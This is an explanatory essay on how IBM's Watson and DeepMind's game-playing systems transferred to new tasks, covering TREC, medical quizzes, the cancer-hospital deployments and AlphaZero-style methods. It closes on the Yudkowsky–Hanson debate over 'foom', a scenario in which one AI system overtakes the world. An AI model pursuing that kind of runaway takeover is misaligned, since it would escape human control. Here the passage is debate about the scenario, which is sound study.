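IBM also built parts of Watson that only a *Jeopardy!* player would need. *Special Questions and techniques*, by Prager, Brown and Chu-Carroll, describes many of them. In one clue, players must name the star of the film *Jerry Maguire* "who automatically maintains your vehicle's speed". The answer is "Tom Cruise control", a phrase Watson was very unlikely to find in any book. Watson used hand-written rules to split the clue in two, found answers to both halves and joined them where they overlapped. Such puzzles make up only about 2 percent of clues, but they often fill a whole category, which is a sixth of a round. About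 13 percent of clues restrict the form of the answer, for example to ten-letter words beginning with W. Programmers wrote a few dozen types of restriction into Watson by hand.

Watson could also infer a restriction on a category's answers during a game. Players hear the right answer after each clue, and Watson compared the answers so far with statistics from about 75,000 earlier ones. If they all fitted a restriction that they were very unlikely to fit by chance, Watson applied it to the rest of the category. In one category, it worked out after three answers that every answer had to contain the letter I four times. However, Watson could only recognise types of restriction that its programmers had already given it.

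Watson's methods for betting, choosing clues and deciding when to buzz were also specific to the game, and Tesauro and colleagues had tuned them in a simulation of *Jeopardy!*. In *Clinical Decision Support*, Kohn (2012), a medical scientist at IBM, listed other ways the show had constrained Watson. It worked only in English, served one questioner at a time, had to respond in three seconds and used a fixed collection of text. It also needed a history of questions and answers to learn from.

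That last requirement matters most for transfer. The model in step 7 learned from old clues how much weight to give each scorer, so it affected every answer Watson gave, even to simple factual questions. Those weights could be wrong for a new kind of question even if every scorer still worked.

### *Jeopardy!* clues and TREC questions

Before Watson, researchers compared question-answering programs at the Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, an annual evaluation run by a US government institute. Programs had a week to answer 500 questions and had to support each answer from a collection of about a million documents. The questions were much simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues, but the two tasks otherwise look very alike, because in both a program has to find a fact in a large amount of text.

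IBM already had a program for TREC called PIQUANT. Four people had worked on it for six years, and it was among the top three to five systems in the evaluation, getting about 33 percent of questions right when it had to answer every one. Ferrucci and colleagues report that IBM spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT to *Jeopardy!* and then tried it on 500 randomly chosen clues. When it had to answer all of them, it got 13 percent right. Even on the 5 percent of clues where it was most confident, it was right only 47 percent of the time. The text it searched contained the answers to more than 90 percent of the clues, so missing information explains little of the failure.

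OpenEphyra, a program developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, did no better. It answered 45 percent of TREC's 2002 questions correctly with the help of live web search, but under 15 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues. IBM made almost no effort to adapt it, and Ferrucci and colleagues accept that both programs would have improved with more tuning. But the team spent many more months adding published methods to its older design, with little effect on either task, and eventually replaced nearly everything, including the basic design.

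In mid-2008, IBM and Carnegie Mellon ran the reverse test, giving DeepQA TREC questions without adapting it to them. Its accuracy was about 35 percent, compared with the more than 50 percent it had reached by then on *Jeopardy!* clues. It lost roughly a third of its accuracy even though the TREC questions were simpler in form. But PIQUANT had managed only about 35 percent after years of work aimed at TREC, so DeepQA was still useful outside the quiz.

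The researchers then adapted DeepQA to TREC questions. In just a few weeks, they added parts of PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that recognised the kinds of answer these questions require. They also used TREC questions to train a new model for weighing the scores. Accuracy rose above 60 percent, while the original PIQUANT and OpenEphyra systems had both stayed below 50 percent. Because the team made both changes together, it is unclear how much each contributed. Part of the credit also belongs to the people who had built the borrowed parts for TREC.

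In a 2010 repeat of the test, Watson scored 51 percent before adaptation and 67 percent after, the latter almost equal to its accuracy on new *Jeopardy!* clues. This time the team also trained the TREC model using some of what the *Jeopardy!* model had learned. The rise in the unadapted score, from 35 to 51 percent, is stronger evidence of Watson's generality than the adapted score. The team had worked mainly on *Jeopardy!* in the two years between the tests, and Watson seems to have improved on TREC questions as a side effect. That would be near transfer, although some of the rise could come from differences between the two sets of TREC questions.

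### A quiz for doctors

Siegel, the Maryland radiologist, argued that DeepQA was more flexible than older medical programs, which required the facts of a case to match a hand-written rule exactly.

IBM started with medical questions that were as close to *Jeopardy!* as possible. They came from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz that the American College of Physicians holds for trainee doctors. A typical question is "Familial adenomatous polyposis is caused by mutations of this gene", and the answer is the APC gene. Ferrucci and colleagues first ran the *Jeopardy!* system unchanged on 188 diagnosis questions from the quiz.

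Slides published by NIST, the institute that runs TREC, list three ways IBM adapted Watson to medicine. IBM added medical content, including textbooks, journals and the *Merck Manual*, a standard guide to diagnosis and treatment. It trained the system on 5,000 Doctor's Dilemma questions to learn new weights for its scorers. Watson also needed new software to analyse medical questions, find candidate answers and judge the evidence.

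William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics at Oregon Health & Science University, discussed IBM's results in The Health Care Blog's *Chapter Nine*. On the 188 questions, which the system had not seen in training, its top ten answers included the right one 49 percent of the time at baseline and 77 percent after full adaptation. The baseline was probably the unchanged *Jeopardy!* system. If so, a program with no medical preparation could include the right answer in a list of ten about half the time, though a doctor would still have had to pick it out.

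Hersh welcomed a scientific evaluation after so many press releases, but he wanted to know how ordinary search would have done. IBM had not tried Google or the medical search service PubMed on the same questions. When he typed the paper's three sample questions into Google, the top result contained the answer each time. Three questions are very few, and Google could search the whole web, while Watson had a fixed collection. Still, a hospital considering buying Watson would want to know whether a free search engine did just as well.

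Hersh also objected that IBM had not published any of the 188 test questions, which made it hard for readers to judge the scores. IBM had not tested the system with real users either, so nobody knew whether it would tell doctors anything new or change their decisions. One reader proposed a contest between Watson and an emergency doctor. Hersh replied that a better study would compare the doctor's performance with and without Watson's help.

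The history of medical software supports him on this. The NIST slides describe MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its recommendations were acceptable in 69 percent of cases, a higher rate than most specialists achieved. Doctors never used it in practice, largely because they lacked access to it and needed more than 30 minutes to enter a patient's details.

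### Patients instead of clues

Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) used harder questions in *WatsonPaths*. Each describes a patient in a paragraph and then asks about the case. One concerns a 63-year-old man whose left hand began to shake at rest two years ago. The tremor now affects his whole arm, his face has little expression and he has difficulty walking. The question is which part of his nervous system is most likely affected, and the answer is the substantia nigra, a part of the brain that Parkinson's disease damages.

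DeepQA was poorly suited to questions about a particular patient. Many of its scorers compared a clue with passages that might state the answer. A single document does state the answer to most *Jeopardy!* clues, but no textbook describes the patient in the question. One passage might connect a resting tremor with Parkinson's disease, and another might connect Parkinson's with the substantia nigra, but the question doesn't mention Parkinson's, so a program has to make the diagnosis before it can use the second passage. Other questions require a program to apply general knowledge to a test result, such as recognising that a haemoglobin concentration of 9 g/dL is low.

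Watson also had trouble with long descriptions. It treated all the text as potentially relevant, so irrelevant details could lower the score of a good answer. Lally and colleagues found that Watson did well on short questions where one phrase pointed strongly to the right disease. It did worse when another detail ruled out the obvious disease, or when the patient had a second symptom that the disease did not explain.

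WatsonPaths kept the medical version of Watson as a component but sent it many small questions. It first picked out the important facts about the patient and turned them into questions, such as which disease causes a resting tremor, an unexpressive face and difficulty in walking. It also worked backwards from the possible answers, with questions such as which disease is most likely to affect the substantia nigra. Parkinson's disease came up in both directions, which connected the symptoms to the answer. WatsonPaths recorded all this as a network of statements and based the strength of each link on Watson's confidence in the answer behind it.

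The program then combined the evidence. Its main method treated each link as an independent reason to believe a statement. Suppose the tremor indicates Parkinson's with a strength of 0.8 and the difficulty in walking indicates it with a strength of 0.4. Both reasons fail with probability (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12, so the probability of Parkinson's is 0.88. A link of strength 0.9 from Parkinson's to the next statement would then pass on 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79.

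This method can go badly wrong. Fever is a well-known sign of Lyme disease, but it has so many other causes that it is weak evidence by itself. Lally and colleagues were working on a version that reasoned from diseases to their symptoms, but it had not detectably improved accuracy, and they thought the rest of the system would have to become more precise before it would. Even the first step, picking out facts and the connections between them, was unreliable. On new cases, the software found only 65 percent of what it should have, and 29 percent of what it found was wrong.

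For the main test, the researchers used 500 multiple-choice questions from commercial exam-preparation material, after developing and training the system on 1,690 others. They left out questions that required images. Guessing would have scored about 19.8 percent. A simple search program, which chose the option that appeared most often in relevant medical passages, scored 30.6 percent. Medical Watson, which received each description as one long question, scored 42.0 percent, and WatsonPaths scored 48.0 percent. All three systems did better on the 156 questions that asked directly for a diagnosis, scoring 41.0, 53.8 and 64.1 percent, respectively.

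The scores on the other 344 questions follow by subtraction. WatsonPaths got about 41 percent of them right and medical Watson about 37 percent, so the added reasoning raised the score by ten points on diagnosis questions but only about four on the others. Some of the others required choosing the most appropriate treatment, which was the kind of help cancer hospitals would want from Watson.

Medical Watson clearly beat the search program, which partly answers Hersh's first criticism. But the program only counted how often each option appeared in 100 passages, and Google would have been much harder to beat.

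### How far the ability carried over

The table gives the main results. "Top ten" means the share of questions for which the right answer was among the program's first ten.

| Questions | Program | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | PIQUANT | Accuracy | About 33% |
| *Jeopardy!* | PIQUANT, after four weeks of adaptation | Accuracy | 13% |
| TREC 2002 | OpenEphyra, with live web search | Accuracy | 45% |
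| *Jeopardy!* | OpenEphyra, barely adapted | Accuracy | Under 15% |
| *Jeopardy!* | DeepQA, 2008 | Accuracy | Over 50% |
| TREC | DeepQA, 2008, unadapted | Accuracy | About 35% |
| TREC | DeepQA, 2008, adapted | Accuracy | Over 60% |
| TREC | DeepQA, 2010, unadapted | Accuracy | 51% |
| TREC | DeepQA, 2010, adapted | Accuracy | 67% |
| Doctor's Dilemma | Watson, baseline | Top ten | 49% |
| Doctor's Dilemma | Watson, adapted to medicine | Top ten | 77% |
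| Patient scenarios | Simple search | Multiple-choice accuracy | 30.6% (diagnosis: 41.0%) |
| Patient scenarios | Watson, adapted to medicine | Multiple-choice accuracy | 42.0% (diagnosis: 53.8%) |
| Patient scenarios | WatsonPaths | Multiple-choice accuracy | 48.0% (diagnosis: 64.1%) |

Watson's 77 percent on Doctor's Dilemma does not show that it did better there than on TREC, where it scored 67 percent. The 77 percent is a top-ten score, meaning a program gets credit even if it ranks nine wrong answers above the right one. On multiple-choice questions with five options, a program could score 100 percent by this measure by listing every option.

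Multiple-choice accuracy also tends to be higher than accuracy on open questions, because guesses are sometimes right. If a program knew the answers to some of the patient questions and guessed blindly at the rest, it would need to know about 35 percent of the answers to score 48.0 percent, and about 28 percent to match medical Watson's 42.0 percent. Real programs usually have partial evidence for an answer, so this correction is rough, but it shows how far both were from reliable diagnosis. General models now answer most exam questions of this kind correctly.

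IBM's researchers and their partners produced most of these figures themselves, which is another reason for caution. Lally and colleagues cite a review of 162 medical decision programs, which were significantly more likely to succeed in trials when their own developers evaluated them. They also mention a 1970s program for diagnosing abdominal pain that matched experienced doctors at the Leeds hospital where it was developed, but did not adapt successfully to other hospitals, even though the task was the same.

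There is therefore limited evidence that the trained system transferred to other kinds of questions. Without adaptation, DeepQA was much less accurate on TREC questions than on *Jeopardy!* clues, even though TREC questions resemble those clues far more closely than a patient's history does. Its unadapted results still improved over two years, so some of what IBM built for the quiz was useful for factual questions in general.

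The method transferred better, but the amount of adaptation varied widely. Adapting it to TREC took a few weeks, helped by components that already existed. Medicine required new texts, thousands of training questions and new components. Patient scenarios also required a second program, WatsonPaths, to do reasoning that DeepQA could not do, and it still got more than half of the patient questions wrong. Lally and colleagues nevertheless expected the biggest further gains to come from improving Watson itself, because every chain of reasoning depended on its answers to smaller questions. Work on *Jeopardy!* had best prepared Watson for the part of the medical task that involved finding facts in text.

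## Watson in cancer hospitals

Exam questions have known answers and tidy descriptions of the patient, whereas cancer hospitals keep messy records and their doctors often disagree about treatment. In 2012 IBM began working with two leading American cancer hospitals, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The projects were separate and had different problems.

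### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson wanted a program called the Oncology Expert Advisor. It would combine a patient's symptoms, gene sequence and pathology reports with doctors' notes and journal articles to help doctors diagnose the patient and choose a treatment. It would also match patients with clinical trials. The project's leader, Lynda Chin, hoped to raise the standard of cancer care worldwide, according to a University of Texas audit quoted by McCallion (2017) in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*.

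Chin's team first had to get Watson to read medical records, which are full of abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes. She told the medical news site STAT that this was "a lot harder than anyone thought". STAT published her account in a September 2017 investigation, which Scientific American also ran as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. In her view, the decisive obstacle was a shortage of data. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which kinds of patient respond to which treatment, and no network of hospitals was supplying more.

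MD Anderson then replaced its records system. The team had trained the Watson program on the old system, and the program did not work with the new one, so some of its information went out of date. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* lists this among the auditors' findings. The project had also switched from leukemia to lung cancer. The plans included trials at other hospitals, but no other hospital ever tried the program.

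The hospital spent $62.1 million on outside firms, not counting its own staff's time. About $39 million went to IBM for a project that began with a $2.4 million contract, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM’s AI Ambitions* (2017). Another $23 million went to the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers for a business plan. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that auditors found the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules. The program also did not go through the usual checks on software development, because Chin had not regarded it as an IT project.

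MD Anderson put the work on hold in late 2016 and invited other companies to bid. Doctors there had never used the program to treat patients. IBM still called the project a success and said the hospital could probably have deployed it. Staff told the auditors that the program's lung cancer advice agreed with experts 90 percent of the time. The auditors gave no opinion on how well the program worked, so their report is good evidence of mismanagement but not of a technical failure.

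The technology analyst Thomas Dinsmore doubts that the records caused the project to fail. He points out in *More Trainwreck Thoughts* that after 18 months the team asked for another $14 million to cover five more types of leukemia, which would make little sense if it had found the records unmanageable. He blames poor leadership and a lack of demand. The request for money doesn't settle the question, because a team can ask for more before it has solved its hardest problem. But Chin told the auditors that partner hospitals had shown "a lack of engagement or interest", which supports his claim about demand.

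### How Watson for Oncology chose a treatment

The work with Memorial Sloan Kettering led to Watson for Oncology, a product IBM sold to hospitals in several countries. Hospital staff entered facts about a patient, such as age, the stage of the cancer and earlier treatments. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing these in and then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The program listed possible treatments in green if recommended, orange if worth considering and red if not recommended. It also supplied supporting journal articles.

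Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatments Watson should recommend. The program searched the literature only for articles to accompany that advice. It did not work out the treatment from the articles, as anyone who had watched the quiz might have assumed.

The evidence Watson cited did not always support its recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes asked it about a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Watson would recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug that Kang normally used only when the cancer had spread there. It supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had spread, and could not explain its choice.

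STAT's reporters watched three Sloan Kettering doctors and five IBM engineers train Watson on bladder cancer. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when a tumour persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation specialist pointed out that not every decision had a trial to support it. They still had to choose colours to rate the treatments. Watson was therefore trained on these doctors' preferences rather than on data about which patients lived longer.

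Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that where trials are lacking, the experience of specialists who have treated thousands of patients is the next best guide, and that patients elsewhere should benefit from it too. The argument is most convincing for hospitals with no specialists of their own. One hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer doctors, and its generalists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time.

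Training by hand was slow. After almost six years, the program covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, said that one conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week, and that Watson could not change nearly as fast.

### What IBM knew about the advice

A second investigation, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*, appeared in July 2018. The reporters had seen parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, a deputy health chief at IBM's Watson Health division, gave in mid-2017. According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

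One example was a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug whose label warns that it can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a test of the system, not advice about a real patient. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the documents. Morris (2018) wrote in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed, but that claim is too strong, because STAT had seen only part of the slides and nobody had checked systematically.

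Norden largely blamed the training. One or two doctors had trained the program for each type of cancer, using patients they had made up. They invented 635 cases for lung cancer but only 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody consulted a statistician about the numbers. Sloan Kettering answered that old records do not reflect the newest treatments, so invented cases could keep the program more up to date. That is a fair reason to use some invented cases, but doctors who invent a patient tend to include only the complications they have thought of, so these cases prepare the program poorly for other complications.

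Few outsiders knew how the training worked. An IBM senior vice president said at a 2018 event that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data". Even researchers who tested the program in South Korea believed it had learned from thousands of real cases.

IBM told Fortune that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation". It said it had released 11 updates in the past year and that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genetics products. The slides were a year old, and IBM may have fixed some faults by then. The number of hospitals is weaker evidence in IBM's favour, since a doctor at Jupiter had told the company that the hospital bought Watson "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases.

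Norden also warned in the slides that IBM's published studies of Watson's agreement with doctors were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". In public, he dismissed calls for a clinical trial by asking whether anyone had ever run a randomized trial of parachutes. In the slides, he had said the reason for not running a rigorous study was that the results might embarrass IBM and damage its business.

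### How often doctors agreed with Watson

Most research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice agreed with that of a panel of doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies with 2,463 patients in China, India and South Korea. It reported that Watson marked the panel's choice green or orange for 81.52 percent of the 1,807 patients in eight of the studies, but the paper's combined counts for early and advanced cancer give a rate of 84.2 percent. When only green counted as agreement, the rate across all 2,463 patients was 52.74 percent.

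The choice of definition matters as much in the individual studies. The table includes two studies from the same Korean hospital, *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) and *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019). The other rows come from a systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, July 2026).

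| Patients | Green only | Green or orange | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 with stomach cancer, South Korea | 41.5% | 87.7% | Choi and colleagues |
| 69 with colorectal cancer, South Korea | 46.4% | 87.0% | Kim and colleagues |
| 638 with breast cancer, India | 62% | 93% | Wu and colleagues |
| 1,301 with breast cancer, China | 25.1% | 69.4% | Wu and colleagues |
| 310 with lung cancer, China | 34.5% | 85.2% | Wu and colleagues |

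Guidelines often allow several treatments for the same patient, which helps explain the gap between the two columns. Kim and colleagues found that the Korean doctors' choices fitted the main American guidelines in 97.1 percent of cases. Watson's suggestions usually did too, but Watson often ranked a different permitted treatment first.

Across 26 studies, Wu and colleagues report that Watson agreed with doctors in 23.2 to 95.83 percent of cases. The highest figure represents 23 of 24 Chinese patients with ovarian cancer, and the lowest comes from 95 Korean patients with breast cancer. The study of the ovarian patients also included 42 people with stomach cancer, and Watson agreed with the doctors on only five of them (11.9 percent), so the full range is wider than the review's summary figures. Small groups and differing definitions of agreement explain some of the variation, but much of the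 rest has to do with where the doctors worked and whom they treated.

Doctors in different countries prefer different treatments. Korean doctors often use S-1, a chemotherapy drug that was not in routine use in the United States. Choi and colleagues list 38 patients for whom Watson's green advice differed from the panel's choice. The panel had chosen S-1 alone for 19 of them. A Danish hospital found that its doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33 percent of cases. The doctors thought Watson relied too heavily on American studies, and the hospital dropped the project.

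Access to drugs also affects how often Watson and doctors agree. In one Chinese study, Watson agreed with the panel on 77 percent of patients receiving additional treatment for early breast cancer but on only 27.5 percent of those whose cancer had spread. In about 40 percent of the disagreements in the second group, Watson had recommended a class of drugs that China had not yet approved.

South Korea provides a clearer case. Its national insurance began to pay for newer biologic drugs for advanced colorectal cancer, and doctors started to prescribe them. Similar cases now had different right answers, but Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy, and its agreement with the doctors fell from 64.2 to 20.3 percent.

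Agreement was also lower for older and frailer patients in many of the studies. Their doctors often chose gentler treatment than the guidelines recommend, after weighing other illnesses and quality of life. Agreement varied with cancer stage too, but not always in the same direction. For colorectal cancer, Zhou and colleagues found 91 percent agreement in stages I to III and 75 percent in stage IV. For lung cancer the figures were 63 and 91 percent, though that difference could be due to chance.

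Much simpler programs often agreed with doctors more than Watson did. Wu and colleagues examined eight studies of decision trees, which work like flowcharts in which each answer about the patient leads to another question or a treatment. In seven of the studies, the programs followed published guidelines and agreed with doctors in 81 to 99 percent of cases. The exception scored 45.1 percent at deciding which skin cancer patients needed a specialised operation. Wu and colleagues group it with the decision trees but also call it a machine-learning algorithm, so it may have been a different kind of program.

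This comparison is unfair because researchers tested the trees in European hospitals, mostly on doctors who already followed similar guidelines, while most of the Watson studies took place in Asia with a program trained in New York. Some of the tree studies also left out patients with incomplete records. But the results show that a program with no language skills can match doctors' choices very often, as long as someone has written down the rules those doctors follow.

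### What agreement cannot show

A high concordance rate is only partly reassuring, because doctors are sometimes wrong. Some of the disagreements that Wu and colleagues describe arose because the panel had departed from accepted guidelines. A program that copied the panel perfectly would repeat such mistakes. A program could do the most good or harm where it disagrees with doctors, but a concordance rate counts every disagreement as a failure, regardless of who was right.

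Agreement can also rise because doctors defer to the program. In an American study of 88 breast cancer patients, doctors inexperienced with the disease agreed with Watson on 62.5 percent of decisions without its help and on 87.9 percent with it. Breast cancer specialists agreed on 80.8 percent either way. The inexperienced doctors may well have made better decisions with Watson's help, but they might have followed bad advice just as readily.

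A few studies did look at survival. In one, stomach cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. But the others tended to be frailer or have more advanced cancer, so they would probably have died sooner whatever Watson recommended. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to use Watson could test whether the program improves survival, but the review found no randomized trials.

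### Whether language was the problem

Many people conclude from this history that skill with language does not carry over to medicine. *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019) gives some support for this, reporting that Watson's language software struggled with medical text in many of its attempted uses. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio explained that such systems could not handle ambiguity and missed subtle clues that a doctor would notice. Chin's trouble with patient records at MD Anderson also supports this conclusion.

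Watson for Oncology, however, is a poor test of this idea, because it did not choose treatments the way DeepQA chose quiz answers. Doctors in New York had already decided what it should recommend, and staff often typed in the facts about the patient. A Danish doctor who disagreed with the advice was therefore disagreeing mainly with those doctors, not with a machine's reading of the literature.

The shared name hid this difference. In IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, Eric Brown, a research director for Watson, described it as a collection of technologies that IBM combined differently for each product. A hospital that bought "Watson" was therefore not buying the system that had beaten Jennings and Rutter, and the match was even weaker evidence for the purchase than it seemed.

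The MD Anderson project came closer to testing language skill because its program had to read doctors' notes. But the hospital changed its records system, the project switched to a different disease, and no partners were interested, so it might have failed even if Watson had read every note perfectly. MIT Technology Review concluded in 2017 that most criticism of Watson was really about IBM's exaggerated promises, and that scarce medical data held back the whole field. It also thought Watson Health would probably become a leader in medical AI, which was too generous. Trials of language models have since tested much more directly whether skill with language carries over to medicine.

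To be useful in a cancer hospital, a program needed reliable patient data, current advice, treatments that local patients could get and doctors with a reason to consult it. Winning at *Jeopardy!* required none of these, so the win could not show whether IBM would meet these needs. Ferrucci had warned colleagues at the time that Watson was not an all-purpose answer machine, according to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?*. Cancer doctors at the University of North Carolina, who had seen the quiz, assumed it was one. Norman Sharpless, who led the work there, said that the doctors and IBM's engineers "talked past each other for about a year".

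Kohn, the IBM medical scientist who had listed the limits of the quiz system, recommended starting with something smaller, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, which IBM could have checked against what happened to patients. He recalled his superiors telling him that he didn't understand. The Danish hospital was similarly practical and compared Watson's advice with its own doctors' decisions before buying. The comparison showed that the program would not fit in easily there, though it could not show whose advice was better.

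IBM ended a related product, Watson for Genomics, in 2020. By July 2021 it had also withdrawn Watson for Oncology and was scaling back Watson Health. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which made it a separate company, Merative.

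## Game-playing programs tested outside their games

IBM rebuilt Watson for each new use, and so much else went wrong at the cancer hospitals that the failures there are weak evidence about the method. Game-playing programs provide better evidence. Researchers have applied the same designs to different games and published what they changed. They have also tested finished programs on slightly altered versions of familiar games and against opponents with odd strategies.

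### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

People supplied most of what Deep Blue used to judge a chess position. In slides for Hot Chips, a conference on chip design, its designers said they planned to include every feature that chess books use to evaluate a position, then add terms for each known weakness of chess computers. The finished machine had 480 chess chips and examined an average of 200 million positions a second. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) name the complex evaluation function as one reason it beat Kasparov, along with the chips and the way it searched.

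Twenty years later, the best chess programs still worked in much the same way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Stockfish, the 2016 champion program, as an example. Stockfish checked a position for features such as pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. Experts had chosen the features and helped to tune the weights. That work would not help a program play Go, which has no pawns or kings.

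AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, has a neural network in place of the hand-built features. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move, *p*, and an estimate of the final result, *v*, where +1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The network starts with random settings, so its first games are nonsense. It improves by reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a system towards actions that earn reward:

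1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move, it searches through many possible continuations. The search favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has not yet explored much.
2. The share of the search that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than *p* because the search has looked ahead.
3. The game ends with a result, *z*.
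4. Training adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*.
5. The next game uses the adjusted network, so its searches begin with better guesses.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss is the error in the predicted result. The second is large when the network gave little probability to moves that the search preferred. The third keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large. Suppose the search puts 60 percent of its effort into a sacrifice to which the network gave a 5 percent probability. That move adds 0.6 × −log 0.05, or about 1.8, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50 percent, the move adds about 0.4.

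Silver and colleagues used this procedure for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two, though 5,000 specialised processors generated its training games. In 100-game matches, it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo. It also won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, that had trained for three days.

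The researchers changed little between games. They kept the same network design and nearly all the same settings, scaling only the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves. They also had to write a description of each game's board, moves and rules. Earlier, when they generalised AlphaGo Zero, they had allowed for draws and removed a trick that relied on a Go board looking the same when rotated.

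The method transferred well between games, but the trained system did not transfer at all. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. The shogi network could not even take in a Go position without being modified, because a shogi board has 81 squares and a Go board has 361 points. A person who knows shogi would at least bring to Go the habit of thinking about an opponent's reply.

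### What the method needed for other tasks

AlphaZero's search relies on the game's rules to work out the board position after each imagined move. Most real problems don't come with such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which doesn't have to be given the rules because it learns to predict what it needs for planning.

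One component of MuZero turns what the program observes, such as a screen or a board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second component takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any points earned. A third uses a hidden state to predict good moves and the eventual result. MuZero can then search ahead by feeding predicted hidden states back into the second and third components. The hidden state doesn't have to represent the board accurately, because MuZero is trained only to predict points, moves and results.

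MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, its median score was 2,041, compared with 1,921 for the previous best program. To achieve these results, Schrittwieser and colleagues had added the learned model, adapted the search to single-player games and games that award points during play, and changed how training measured errors in Atari scores. MuZero had to learn each game from scratch, and the researchers did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

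DeepMind then applied the method outside games, to the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices usually takes eight multiplications of numbers, but the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Such shortcuts matter because computers multiply larger matrices all the time. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) introduced AlphaTensor, a program that searches for these shortcuts. It is based on AlphaZero, according to *AlphaTensor*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk. It treats the search as a game for one player, who wins by finding a correct procedure in few steps. DeepMind (2022) reports that the team also had to add artificial training examples and a way to exploit the symmetries of the problem. Starting without any existing shortcuts, AlphaTensor rediscovered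 Strassen's, then found faster ones than any previously known for many sizes of matrix.

DeepMind's AlphaDev, published in 2023, applied the approach to sorting, a basic computing task. It built short programs one machine instruction at a time and earned rewards for making them correct and fast. The team needed a network that could process computer code instead of a board.

The method therefore worked on problems well beyond board games, but skilled researchers first had to turn each new problem into a game. In all these cases, a computer could check an attempt exactly and with little computation, as it can in a game.

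### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", a scenario in which a single AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Much of the dispute was about what makes a system broadly capable. Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, the general design of a mind, while Hanson emphasised the enormous amount of specific knowledge and skill that a mind accumulates.

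In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson used Watson to support his view that most recent successes in AI came from combining many small contributions and owed little to new architecture. Watson fits that description well, with its more than 50 scoring programs and hand-written rules for puns.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero does not fit Hanson's view that AI progress depends on many specialised parts from many companies. The program used a single network with no hand-made features and no human games, yet surpassed every earlier version of AlphaGo. DeepMind had discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and got a better player. On Hanson's view, Yudkowsky argued, that knowledge should have been a barrier to fast progress, and one laboratory should not have been able to get so far ahead with such a simple design. He accepted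 that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that if Hanson were right, even narrow systems should not have improved like this.

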